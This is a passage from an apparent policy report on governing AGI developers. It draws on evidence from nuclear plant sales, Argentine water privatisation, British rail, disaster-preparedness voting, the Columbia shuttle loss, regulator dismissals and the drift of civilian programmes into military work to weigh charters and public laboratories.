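| Initiating events | 0.86 | −17% (−36% to +6%) | −28% (−44% to −9%) |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% (−77% to +25%) | −54% (−80% to +10%) |
| Escalated enforcement | 0.44 | −35% (−60% to +6%) | −42% (−67% to −1%) |

All three total effects point towards better safety, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate for initiating events is about one fewer event per reactor every seven years.

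The last column is more favourable because the reactors ran for more of the year after the sales, so there was more time for accidents to happen. That column is the better guide to how carefully the new owners ran their plants, though people living nearby would care more about the total.

Hausman also estimated that workers' total radiation exposure fell by 25% and the average worker's exposure by 18%. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the one for total exposure changes when she leaves out the Northeast, where most of the sales took place.

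Her checks mostly support the method. Before the sales, the two groups of reactors had similar safety records and trends. The improvement after the sales grew over time, as it would if the new owners were learning. The exception is enforcement actions, which had been rising at the reactors that were later sold, so part of the subsequent fall may have been a return to normal.

Hausman also considered whether the new owners were better at concealing problems. The NRC can act against an operator that withholds information or punishes workers for raising safety concerns. Both kinds of violation became less common at the reactors after the sales, although they were too rare to be conclusive. The change of owner and the end of price regulation also happened at almost the same time, so she cannot say which had the effect.

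A replication weakens the case for an improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and less significant, and it was consistently insignificant without 2008 and 2009, so the evidence of a benefit is fragile. But they did not report that safety had worsened, which critics of the sales had predicted. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they had raised.

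### Why an idle reactor costs a market seller more

Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. If the market price is 4.05 cents, a nuclear plant earns an operating profit of 1.88 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so each idle day costs an independent owner about $450,000 in lost operating profit.

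When a price-regulated utility's plant breaks down, the utility has to replace the electricity from a more expensive plant, but it can often charge its customers for the extra cost. If the commission let it pass on 80% of that cost, the utility would lose only about $90,000 a day, so it would have less reason to prevent the breakdown or hurry the repair.

Reactor output rose, as this reasoning predicts. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because outages were shorter. In a 2011 working paper, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

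Some of this gain may have been recovery from a bad period. A few plants had long outages from 1996 to 1998, so the reactors that utilities later transferred produced 70% of their designed output in those years, compared with 82% for the others. However, Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found the increase again with more years of data.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the analysis to reactors around the world and found that the effect on reliability varied widely, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. American reactors also outperformed those in some countries that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully, so market prices alone do not explain the American record.

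A reactor's owner, unlike the private manager in Hart and colleagues' model, bears part of the damage from cutting costs, because a fault that stops the reactor also stops the owner's income. Hausman explains her results by saying that the new owners improved maintenance to avoid outages, and that much of this maintenance also improved safety.

This incentive is weaker for hazards that do not interrupt production. Hausman gives spent-fuel storage and site security as possible examples. Neglecting them would cost the owner little unless the NRC noticed and ordered a shutdown. In a 2014 summary of the research for an LSE blog, Hausman adds that an owner might also skip repairs at a plant about to close, because there would be no future profits to protect. She considers strict safety regulation essential, since the law limits what an operator must pay after a catastrophe. Her indicators do not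 directly measure changes in the risk of a catastrophe.

### Water in Argentina

The nuclear sales mostly moved reactors between private owners. Argentina's water reforms in the 1990s are a better test of public ownership because they transferred local water companies from the state to private operators. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared child mortality in the municipalities that privatised, about 30% of the country's total, with mortality in those that did not. *Could privatizing the sanitation sector help combat infant mortality?*, a summary from IDP, a Brazilian university, puts the sample at 165,542 child deaths between 1990 and 1999.

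Marginal Revolution's *Water of Life* (2005) quotes the main results. Child mortality in the areas that privatised was 8% lower than it would have been under public ownership, and the effect was largest, at 26%, in the poorest areas.

Galiani and colleagues also separated the deaths by cause. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, while privatisation had no association with deaths unrelated to water. If the areas that privatised had just been getting richer or building better hospitals, deaths from many causes should have fallen. That pattern makes the Argentine result more convincing than most comparisons of public and private water systems.

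The study's result may have had more to do with money than with care, however. Argentina's government had large deficits and high inflation in the late 1980s, so a public utility would have struggled to invest. A new owner could also save lives by connecting more poor households, even if the water in the existing pipes was no cleaner. An AGI laboratory funded by a rich government would not have these problems, at least at first. The study is therefore good evidence that private owners need not sacrifice public health, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a public AI laboratory would behave.

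### Railways in Britain

From April 1994, the British government privatised British Rail and split it into about 100 organisations. The reform covered the whole main-line network, so there was no unreformed part to use for comparison. Andrew Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, therefore projected the falling accident rates of 1967 to 1993 forward to 2003 and compared the projection with the actual rates.

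According to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), Evans found that most types of accident fell faster after privatisation than before. He estimated that crashes had probably killed about 150 fewer people than they would have if the earlier trends had continued. The rail analyst Christian Wolmer disagreed, arguing that the sale had contributed to crashes, including the one at Hatfield.

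Both could be right, since a reform can cause one crash and prevent several others. The projection is the bigger weakness. Suppose a railway has 100 accidents a year and expects the number to fall by 5% annually, to 63 after nine years. If better signals would have produced a 6% annual fall under any owner, it would have 57, and privatisation would wrongly get the credit for the difference.

In a report for the International Transport Forum, Evans reviewed the few studies of rail reform in Britain, Japan, Australia, North America and the European Union, and found no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety. This doesn't prove that restructuring was harmless, but it counts against the view that splitting up and selling a dangerous industry always makes it less safe.

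### What carries over to AI

The American reactors left price regulation but stayed under strict safety regulation. An AI charter could likewise include mandatory tests and a power to halt releases but no price controls. Price rules like those Narechania and Sitaraman propose for cloud providers might help customers, but the nuclear record gives no reason to expect them to make AI models safer. A commission that let a developer recover all its costs from customers could even weaken the developer's incentive to avoid failures.

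Market incentives may have protected the public from unsafe reactors, but they are much less likely to protect it from an unsafe AI model. A model that helps a few users do serious harm can keep earning money from everyone else. Poor security around a model's weights, like poor security at a reactor site, costs the owner nothing until somebody exploits it. A regulator could make these faults expensive by stopping sales, but it would have to recognise them first. NRC inspectors knew which valves and pumps to examine, whereas an AGI developer's worst hazards may be ones that nobody has seen yet.

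The profit motive can also discourage safety work, because a reactor's owner has to weigh the income lost during a maintenance shutdown against the cost of a later breakdown. The new owners were running finished plants and did not need to be first with a new design. An AI developer in a race does need to be first, so the same motive might lead it to shorten its tests.

Measuring a charter's effect would be difficult too. Hausman had 2,245 annual observations of initiating events and still could not rule out that the sales had no effect on the total. Suppose five AI developers each have one comparable incident a year, or 25 in five years. A 17% improvement would prevent about four of them, but chance commonly moves a count of 25 by about five in either direction.

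A national charter that covered every large developer at once would leave researchers in Evans's position, with only a projection for comparison. Covering some developers before others would provide a comparison group, but racing between developers would distort the result. A rival might cut safety work to exploit a chartered firm's delay, which would make the charter look better than it was. Alternatively, the rival might feel less pressure and take more care, which would make the charter look worse.

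Legislators could make a charter's effect on safety easier to measure by requiring developers to report incidents under fixed definitions, starting several years before any charter took effect. Hausman could check the reactors' earlier trends only because the NRC had collected data on most of her measures for years before the first sale.

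## Elections, budgets and political appointments

Collecting incident data for years before a charter takes effect would cost money now, and most of the benefit would come under a later government. Much safety work has the same problem. Whether elected officials fund it depends partly on whether voters reward them for doing so. Some of the best evidence on how voters respond comes from studies of floods, storms and earthquakes.

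### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared two kinds of federal spending in counties across the United States. Relief helps people after a disaster, for example by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness limits the damage in advance, for example through flood defences. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they estimated how both kinds of spending over the previous three years affected a county's vote for the president's party. In simplified form, their model is:

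vote = *β*₁(damage) + *β*₂(relief) + *β*₃(preparedness) + *β*₄(previous vote) + county effect + year effect

The county effect accounts for a county's fixed features, such as lying on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for national conditions, such as the economy. The model uses the natural logarithm of one plus dollars spent per person, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before.

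In the fuller version of the model, the estimate for relief, *β*₂, is 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person therefore adds 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the vote for the president's party. That is roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimate for preparedness, *β*₃, is −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to +0.07, and the top of that range is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

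This indifference was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The $15 is an average, and additional projects would probably prevent less damage per dollar, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

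Voters' short memories do not seem to explain the result. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, and preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared benefits, such as clearing debris, did not. AI safety is also a shared benefit. When a test stops a dangerous release, nobody receives a cheque or can see what would have happened otherwise.

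Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. However, voters were still judging the response to a disaster, which gives officials little reason to prevent one.

A large enough disaster can create demand for prevention, but the demand may not last. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys counted priorities differently, which may account for some of the fall. A serious AI accident might give legislators a similarly short time to act, so it would help to have a bill ready that did not need a new vote every year.

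Healy and Malhotra studied government spending, but a charter would make companies pay for most of the safety work, so a politician could support that work without cutting another programme or raising taxes. A public laboratory would have to request its safety budget every year, alongside programmes that send money directly to voters.

### Spending before elections

A political budget cycle is the tendency of governments to spend more or tax less before an election. In *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, Brender and Drazen (2005) found larger deficits in election years across a large group of countries, but the pattern disappeared when they left out new democracies.

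For the United States, the size of the total budget is less of a worry than how it is spent. In a 2010 study of Colombian municipalities, Drazen and Eslava found that before elections, local governments increased spending aimed at particular voters and cut other spending. A safety programme could lose money in the same way without any change in the total.

### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle programme shows how budget cuts and a political deadline can affect a public agency. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

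The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and NASA had repeatedly taken money from it to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. Those overruns had also damaged the agency's standing with the White House and Congress, so it was under pressure to prove it could keep to a budget and schedule. NASA promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

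In October 2002 another shuttle, Atlantis, had lost foam from the same part of its tank. Managers did not classify this as a problem to fix before the next flight, and launches continued. Grounding the shuttles to redesign the foam would have put the Node 2 date at risk. After foam hit Columbia, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers stopped the requests. The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

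Investigators who start from a disaster can make its causes look more obvious than they were, and many agencies lose funding without having a fatal accident. But the Columbia accident undermines one argument for a monopoly. In the 2013 racing model, a developer without rivals chooses perfect safety because it has no reason to hurry. NASA had no competitor in launching Node 2, but it hurried to keep a promise to the politicians who funded it. A president could easily put a national AGI project under the same pressure by announcing a completion date.

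The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A public laboratory or a chartered company could copy this arrangement. The chief safety officer in Jayapal's framework is fairly similar, but the company would set that officer's budget unless the charter did.

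### Who runs the agency

Elections can also affect safety through control over appointments. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (David Lewis, 2007) found that the George W. Bush administration gave systematically lower management grades to federal programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs than to those under career civil servants.

The appointees tended to have more education and more varied work experience, but neither was associated with better grades. Career managers had more experience of their own bureaus and stayed longer, and both were associated with better grades. The gap in grades may overstate the harm that appointees do, because a president might send them to programmes already in trouble. The grades also measured management in general, of which safety is only a part. Even so, the findings are a reason to let career staff run AI testing, because learning how models fail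 takes time.

Recent dismissals have reached commissioners as well as bureau chiefs. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had supervised the reactors in Hausman's study. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. His term ran through 2029 (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner*, 2025).

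Trump fired Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, soon after ordering a reform of the commission and complaining that it had failed to approve commercial reactors. The dismissal email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson called his removal contrary to law (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025).

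The NRC replied that it had worked with fewer than five commissioners before. These accounts give no evidence that any reactor became less safe, and a regulator can be too slow. But an AI regulator who held up a release the president wanted would be in a similar position to Hanson, and what happened to him might influence the regulator's decision.

Government-owned companies are also exposed to political dismissals. In March and April 2025, Trump dismissed two directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company. That left its nine-seat board with four members, one short of a quorum, so it could not make major new decisions. After similar dismissals, a government-owned AI developer with such a board could keep running its existing systems while nobody had the authority to change its safety policy.

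### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal raised the question of whether Congress can limit a president's power to fire regulators. The Supreme Court answered it a year later in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members could by law be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump had fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this kind of removal protection.

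The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. A democratic argument also supports this, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the decision would turn dozens of independent commissions into purely executive agencies.

Lawyers differ on how far the ruling reaches. The Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) treats it as ending the protection at agencies such as the federal energy regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the court ruled only on the FTC, but says similar protections elsewhere are now on weak legal ground.

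On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to keep removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It relied on the bank's distinct history and on the founders' view that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy. Jayapal's framework borrows from bank charters, but that would not bring her National AI Charter Authority under the exception, because the exception does not rest on bank regulation.

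The authority would almost certainly exercise executive power as the court understands it. The Congressional Research Service lists making binding rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency and suing in the government's name as examples of such power. An authority that grants charters and enforces their conditions would do at least some of this. Its members could therefore lose their jobs at any time, even if the law gave them fixed terms. The court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints, so the authority's senior testers may not be protected either.

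Congress could still require a quorum before an agency acts, or a supermajority for certain decisions, and the Senate could refuse to confirm a president's nominees. If a president dismissed the opposition's members, the agency could then lack the votes to approve a model until the Senate confirmed replacements, as could the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

If the board loses its quorum, the effect on safety depends on the default rule. Releases stop if companies need the board's approval, but all of them can go ahead if companies may release models unless the board objects. Jayapal's framework requires federal approval for high-risk systems, which is the safer default. Emergency shutdowns need the opposite rule, taking effect unless the board objects, because otherwise a president could block them by dismissing enough members to break the quorum.

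A mistake would also be hard to reverse. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, noted that a president would probably veto a bill to take power from an agency that he now controls. Congress might therefore need two-thirds of both houses to weaken a charter authority that a simple majority had created.

### Fees and ten-year charters

The charter fees and ten-year terms in Jayapal's framework could keep politicians at a distance without relying on removal protection.

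Fees protect a regulator from budget cuts only if it can spend them without congressional approval. The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. An AI authority funded the same way could collect ample fees and still have its budget cut. If the law let it spend its fees freely, Congress would lose one of its remaining means of restraining an agency that the president controls.

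Fees also create a conflict of interest when few companies pay them. Suppose five developers each pay $40 million a year. Revoking one charter would cost the authority a fifth of its income, giving it a financial reason to be lenient. Congress could avoid this by setting the authority's total budget in law and dividing the cost among the remaining companies.

A ten-year charter would run through five House elections and at least two presidential ones. It would give a company some protection from a hostile new government, because officials would have to prove a violation before revoking the charter. The safety conditions would remain in force throughout, and the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal describes compliance as a condition for staying in the industry. But officials could still relax enforcement after any election.

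The long term also raises the stakes of each renewal. If Congress approved all the largest developers in one year, a single Congress would decide all their renewals ten years later. Staggering the dates would limit the influence of any one election, but rival companies would then face different majorities, which might set different safety conditions.

### The federal AI standards centre

The government's own AI testing body has had even less protection. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

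Congress had never formally authorised the institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so changing its name and purpose did not require a vote. The new name alone does not prove the centre does less for safety. By June 2026 the White House was asking developers for early access to their models so officials could examine them, which suggests the administration still saw a use for testing.

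Money has been a constraint from the beginning. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would give the centre a legal basis and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending bills.

The draft would also let the centre keep the fees it collected for licensing private verifiers and pay critical technical experts more, according to Roll Call. Higher pay matters because AI companies want to hire the same people. But the centre's authority would end three years after the draft became law. If it became law in 2027, the authority would expire in 2030, under the president elected in 2028. An expiry date prompts legislators to revisit rules for a fast-changing technology, but it also lets opponents close the centre by not renewing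 its authority.

### The November 2026 elections

The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the poll combined two issues, and someone who is angry about a data centre's electricity use may not care about catastrophic risk. The result therefore may not mean that AI safety is an exception to the neglect that Healy and Malhotra found.

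Democrats have not settled on a plan. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses.

Some work also crosses party lines. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and inform Congress about the causes of AI failures. But Trahan may move ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build its successors.

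Much of the oversight agenda concerns past events, including the administration's decisions on selling Nvidia chips to China and whether AI companies disclosed safety incidents. These investigations can reveal faults that a law should fix, but they also fit the pattern in disaster spending, where politicians gain more by responding to a failure than by preventing one. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to stop companies from deploying models with catastrophic risks.

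Democrats can hold hearings and reject nominees without Trump's approval, but a charter law would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. States may therefore act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and they won full control of six more state governments. One president would find it harder to capture several state regulators, though a national swing like this one can change many states at once.

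### Investors are impatient too

Private developers do not necessarily take a longer view than politicians. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed more than 400 American financial executives. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Listed companies report earnings every quarter, so their next deadline is usually much closer than a politician's next election.

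Those answers were about what executives said they would do, and share prices also reflect profits that investors expect many years ahead. Investors have funded AI developers through years of heavy losses because they expect such profits. But they look ahead only to costs and profits that they expect to share.

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million now and prevents an average of $1.5 billion of harm later, the ratio Healy and Malhotra found for disaster preparedness. If the company would pay for only 5% of the harm, the precaution would save it $75 million, so even a very patient investor would reject it. A politician who expected no votes in return would not spend public money on it either.

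That politician might still vote to make the company pay, especially just after an accident. The company would then be $25 million better off if it got the requirement dropped before spending the money, and it could keep lobbying long after voters had lost interest.

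## Civilian programmes drawn into military and intelligence work

Critics of charters and public ownership expect a government that fears a foreign enemy to redirect an AGI developer to military work, even if the developer's founders promised otherwise. Such a government has strong reasons to want better weapons, and voters rarely reward it for preventing accidents. Three American cases help test the critics' expectation. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had civilian leaders but worked mainly on nuclear weapons. NASA, the civilian space agency, designed the Space Shuttle partly around military needs. COMSAT, a satellite company that Congress created in 1962, kept mostly to civilian work.

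### Civilian control of the atom

The army ran the Manhattan Project, and after the war Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to five civilian commissioners. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had led the Tennessee Valley Authority.

The Atomic Energy Commission was under civilian control but did military work. *Closing the Circle* (Gosling and Fehner, 1994), a draft Department of Energy history, points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made "assuring the common defense and security" the commission's paramount objective. A Military Liaison Committee advised the commission on weapons. According to an NRC history, the Act mentioned peaceful uses only in passing and did not let private companies develop atomic power commercially.

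Military demand grew as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Between 1947 and 1952 the AEC started building ten reactors to make plutonium and tritium for bombs, two new plants to enrich uranium, a second weapons laboratory and a test site in Nevada. The Department of Energy's *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom* (1996) reports that American mines produced 38,000 tons of uranium ore in 1948 and 5.2 million tons in 1958, almost all of it for weapons. By the mid-1990s the United States had spent about $300 billion, in 1995 dollars, on developing, making and testing nuclear weapons.

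Congress had put defence first from the beginning, so the Atomic Energy Commission is not a clear case of redirection. But it is a warning about relying on civilian control, a popular safeguard. Civilians in charge of a technology will still build weapons if the law requires it, and Lilienthal's democratic ideals as chairman made little difference to what the factories produced.

### How production came before waste

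The neglect of waste began during the Second World War. Du Pont, the chemical company that ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, put its most radioactive liquid waste in underground tanks as a stopgap. The government had agreed to take ownership of the waste, so Du Pont had little reason to look for a permanent solution. Everyone expected to deal with the problem after the war.

Secrecy kept outsiders from objecting. State and local health departments normally reviewed industrial plants, but nobody outside the Manhattan Project reviewed its plants, and the project set its own radiation limits. General Leslie Groves, who led it, wanted each person to know what the job required "and nothing else". Sites therefore struggled to learn from one another's mistakes.

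The AEC kept most of this system. GAO notes that the commission and its successors have had legal authority since 1946 to regulate their own nuclear and worker safety. Resources' *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex* explains that officials thought the urgency of weapons production made complete self-regulation necessary.

In 1947 the commission sought advice from a Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board made up mainly of outside experts. In its April 1948 report, the board praised much of the radiation protection for workers but was far more critical of waste disposal. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, released radioactive and toxic liquids into a river upstream of a major water intake, and Los Alamos dumped its waste in nearby canyons. The board warned that continuing current methods for decades would present "the gravest of problems".

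The commission and its contractors fixed some minor hazards within a day of an inspection but, according to Gosling and Fehner, largely ignored the advice on organisation. The board wanted a division responsible for health throughout the complex. Instead, the AEC hired one of its advisers, Arthur Gorman, to run a sanitary engineering branch with a staff of one and hardly any power beyond persuasion. In October 1949 the commission announced that its waste practices had "successfully protected workers and the public".

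Workers' health received more attention than waste because accidents interrupted production. Contamination wasted scarce materials and put trained people out of action, and the project's medical chief thought the savings "amply repaid" the cost of better precautions. A tank of waste did not slow production. In Hausman's account, private reactor owners face the same temptation. A production target can distort a public agency's safety work much as profit distorts a company's.

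The board's findings suggest that strict supervision mattered more than whether the supervisor was military or civilian. Los Alamos, which the University of California ran, had escaped safety control from headquarters and had the worst record in the complex. Industrial contractors such as Du Pont did much better than the universities, and the board suspected that close supervision by the wartime army had helped. But nobody had both the power and the motive to supervise waste.

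### The split of 1974

The AEC also promoted civilian nuclear power while regulating its safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which advocates nuclear energy, illustrates the conflict between these two roles with a reactor that a group of utilities proposed in Michigan in 1956. The AEC's expert committee advised internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". The commission issued a construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

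Congress passed a law in 1974 to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated civilian reactors and had no duty to promote them. The weapons plants shared their origins and much of their technology with the civilian industry, but they continued to regulate themselves under a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Problems could stay hidden longer at the nuclear weapons plants than at civilian reactors. The public learned at once about the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a civilian plant, in 1979, but waste at the weapons plants built up for decades with little outside attention. Senator John Glenn of Ohio learned of the problems at Fernald, a uranium plant in his state, when residents asked him to visit in 1985. He later summarised the attitude he had found there and elsewhere as "The Russians are coming;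 we have got to produce."

Outside regulators gained oversight of the weapons plants in stages. Court rulings, notably *LEAF v. Hodel* in 1984, gave the Environmental Protection Agency authority to enforce environmental law at the plants, and several states won similar powers. Congress then created the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board (2002) explains that the public and Congress had lost trust in the Department of Energy's "self-policing".

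Rocky Flats, in Colorado, made the plutonium triggers for warheads. A fire in 1957 and leaking drums had spread plutonium onto land around the plant. In 1989 FBI agents raided it, looking for evidence of regulatory violations, and its plutonium operations stopped that November. Other major weapons factories also closed in the late 1980s. The Department of Energy had planned to reopen them, but the collapse of the Soviet Union removed most of the demand, so outside regulation was not the only reason the pollution ended.

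Almost fifty years after the war, Hanford was still storing high-level waste in tanks, which had been a wartime stopgap. GAO's *Managing the Environmental Cleanup of DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1991) put the amount there at nearly 57 million gallons. One tank was at risk of exploding until the Department of Energy installed a pump. Nationwide, more than 300,000 barrels of plutonium-contaminated waste were in storage or underground.

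Glenn told the Senate in 1994 that the estimated cost of cleaning up the whole complex had risen from $8–12 billion to $300 billion in about a decade. The later figure is roughly what the United States had spent on the weapons. It was uncertain, partly because nobody yet knew how to do some of the cleanup.

Postponing a cost can be sensible. If money earns 5% a year after inflation, a $300 billion bill due in forty years is equal to about $43 billion today. A government that feared a Soviet attack might have knowingly accepted such a bill. But self-regulation and secrecy left the AEC unable to make this calculation in 1948. The advisory board found that even simple records of pollution in nearby streams were "almost wholly lacking".

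Some of the old habits continued after the Cold War. In 1990 David Nochumson, who managed the monitoring of radioactive air emissions at Los Alamos, discovered that the laboratory was breaking the Clean Air Act. He proposed a fix, but his supervisors did not carry it out. One threatened to abolish his job, and others told him to write only positive things about the laboratory. In 1994 a Department of Labor judge ordered the laboratory to reinstate him and pay damages. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a report to Congress, listed the federal government among the leading contributors to environmental contamination. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that one of the report's main recommendations was to replace the Department of Energy's self-regulation of radioactive waste with an independent authority.

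### A shuttle for the military

NASA struggled to pay for its civilian mission. After the first moon landings it wanted space stations and a journey to Mars, but President Nixon rejected these plans and cut its budget. The only crewed programme it could still hope for was a reusable shuttle, which now had no space station to supply. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA found another purpose for the shuttle.

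NASA argued that a single reusable vehicle, the space shuttle, could launch every American satellite, public and private, at much lower cost. In theory, 50 flights a year would justify the investment. NASA could reach that number only if the Department of Defense also launched its satellites on the shuttle, so the military was in a strong position to set conditions.

The US Air Force wanted the space shuttle to carry a 40,000-pound load in a 60-foot bay. For some missions, it also wanted the shuttle to take off from the West Coast, circle the Earth once over the poles and land back at the launch site. The Earth's rotation would move the runway east during the orbit, so the shuttle would have to steer about 1,100 miles towards it on the way down. This required large triangular wings and a stronger heat shield.

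At the same time, the White House budget office limited NASA's development spending. NASA gave up its plan for a fully reusable vehicle and chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but had never been used on a crewed spacecraft. It also accepted a design with no crew escape system because it believed the shuttle would be far safer than earlier spacecraft. The investigators concluded that a shuttle "designed to be all things to all people" was inherently riskier than one with more realistic goals.

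The military's contribution to that risk cannot be separated from the effect of the budget. Any reusable orbiter would have needed a heat shield, and a smaller orbiter might have been just as vulnerable to the foam that destroyed Columbia. Astronauts flew for thirty years on wings designed to meet the military's requirement, but no shuttle ever launched from the West Coast, and the mission the wings were designed for never took place.

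NASA voluntarily changed the shuttle's design to win support. This helped the programme in 1979, when it was about $1 billion over budget and President Carter ordered a review. A key reason for continuing was that the shuttle would launch the intelligence satellites he needed to check Soviet compliance with an arms treaty. NASA remained a civilian agency, and by the end of 1985 the shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites and had orders for 44 more commercial launches.

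A public AI laboratory could end up in a similar position. Schneier and Sanders want their proposed national laboratories to build useful civilian tools, but managers who have to ask Congress for money every year would soon notice which committees have the largest budgets, and they might offer to adapt the laboratory's models for the armed forces before the military asked. A rule against military orders would not prevent this, because the laboratory would be making the offer.

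### A satellite company that stayed civilian

COMSAT is the closest of the three to a chartered company. Congress created it through *Public Law 87-624* (1962), the Communications Satellite Act, to represent the United States in a worldwide satellite system. Private investors owned its shares and elected twelve of its fifteen directors, and the president appointed the other three.

COMSAT had close personal ties to the military. *Live via Satellite*, a history of the company, reports that its first president, Joseph Charyk, had been Under Secretary of the Air Force. Charyk recalled in an interview for COMSAT Legacy that he had also been the Air Force's chief scientist.

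COMSAT still did what Congress had created it to do. In April 1965 it launched Early Bird, the first purely commercial satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. *Domestic Satellite, 1970*, a collection of government papers, includes an official assessment that the company and its partners had "largely achieved" the basic goal of Congress, and much faster than expected.

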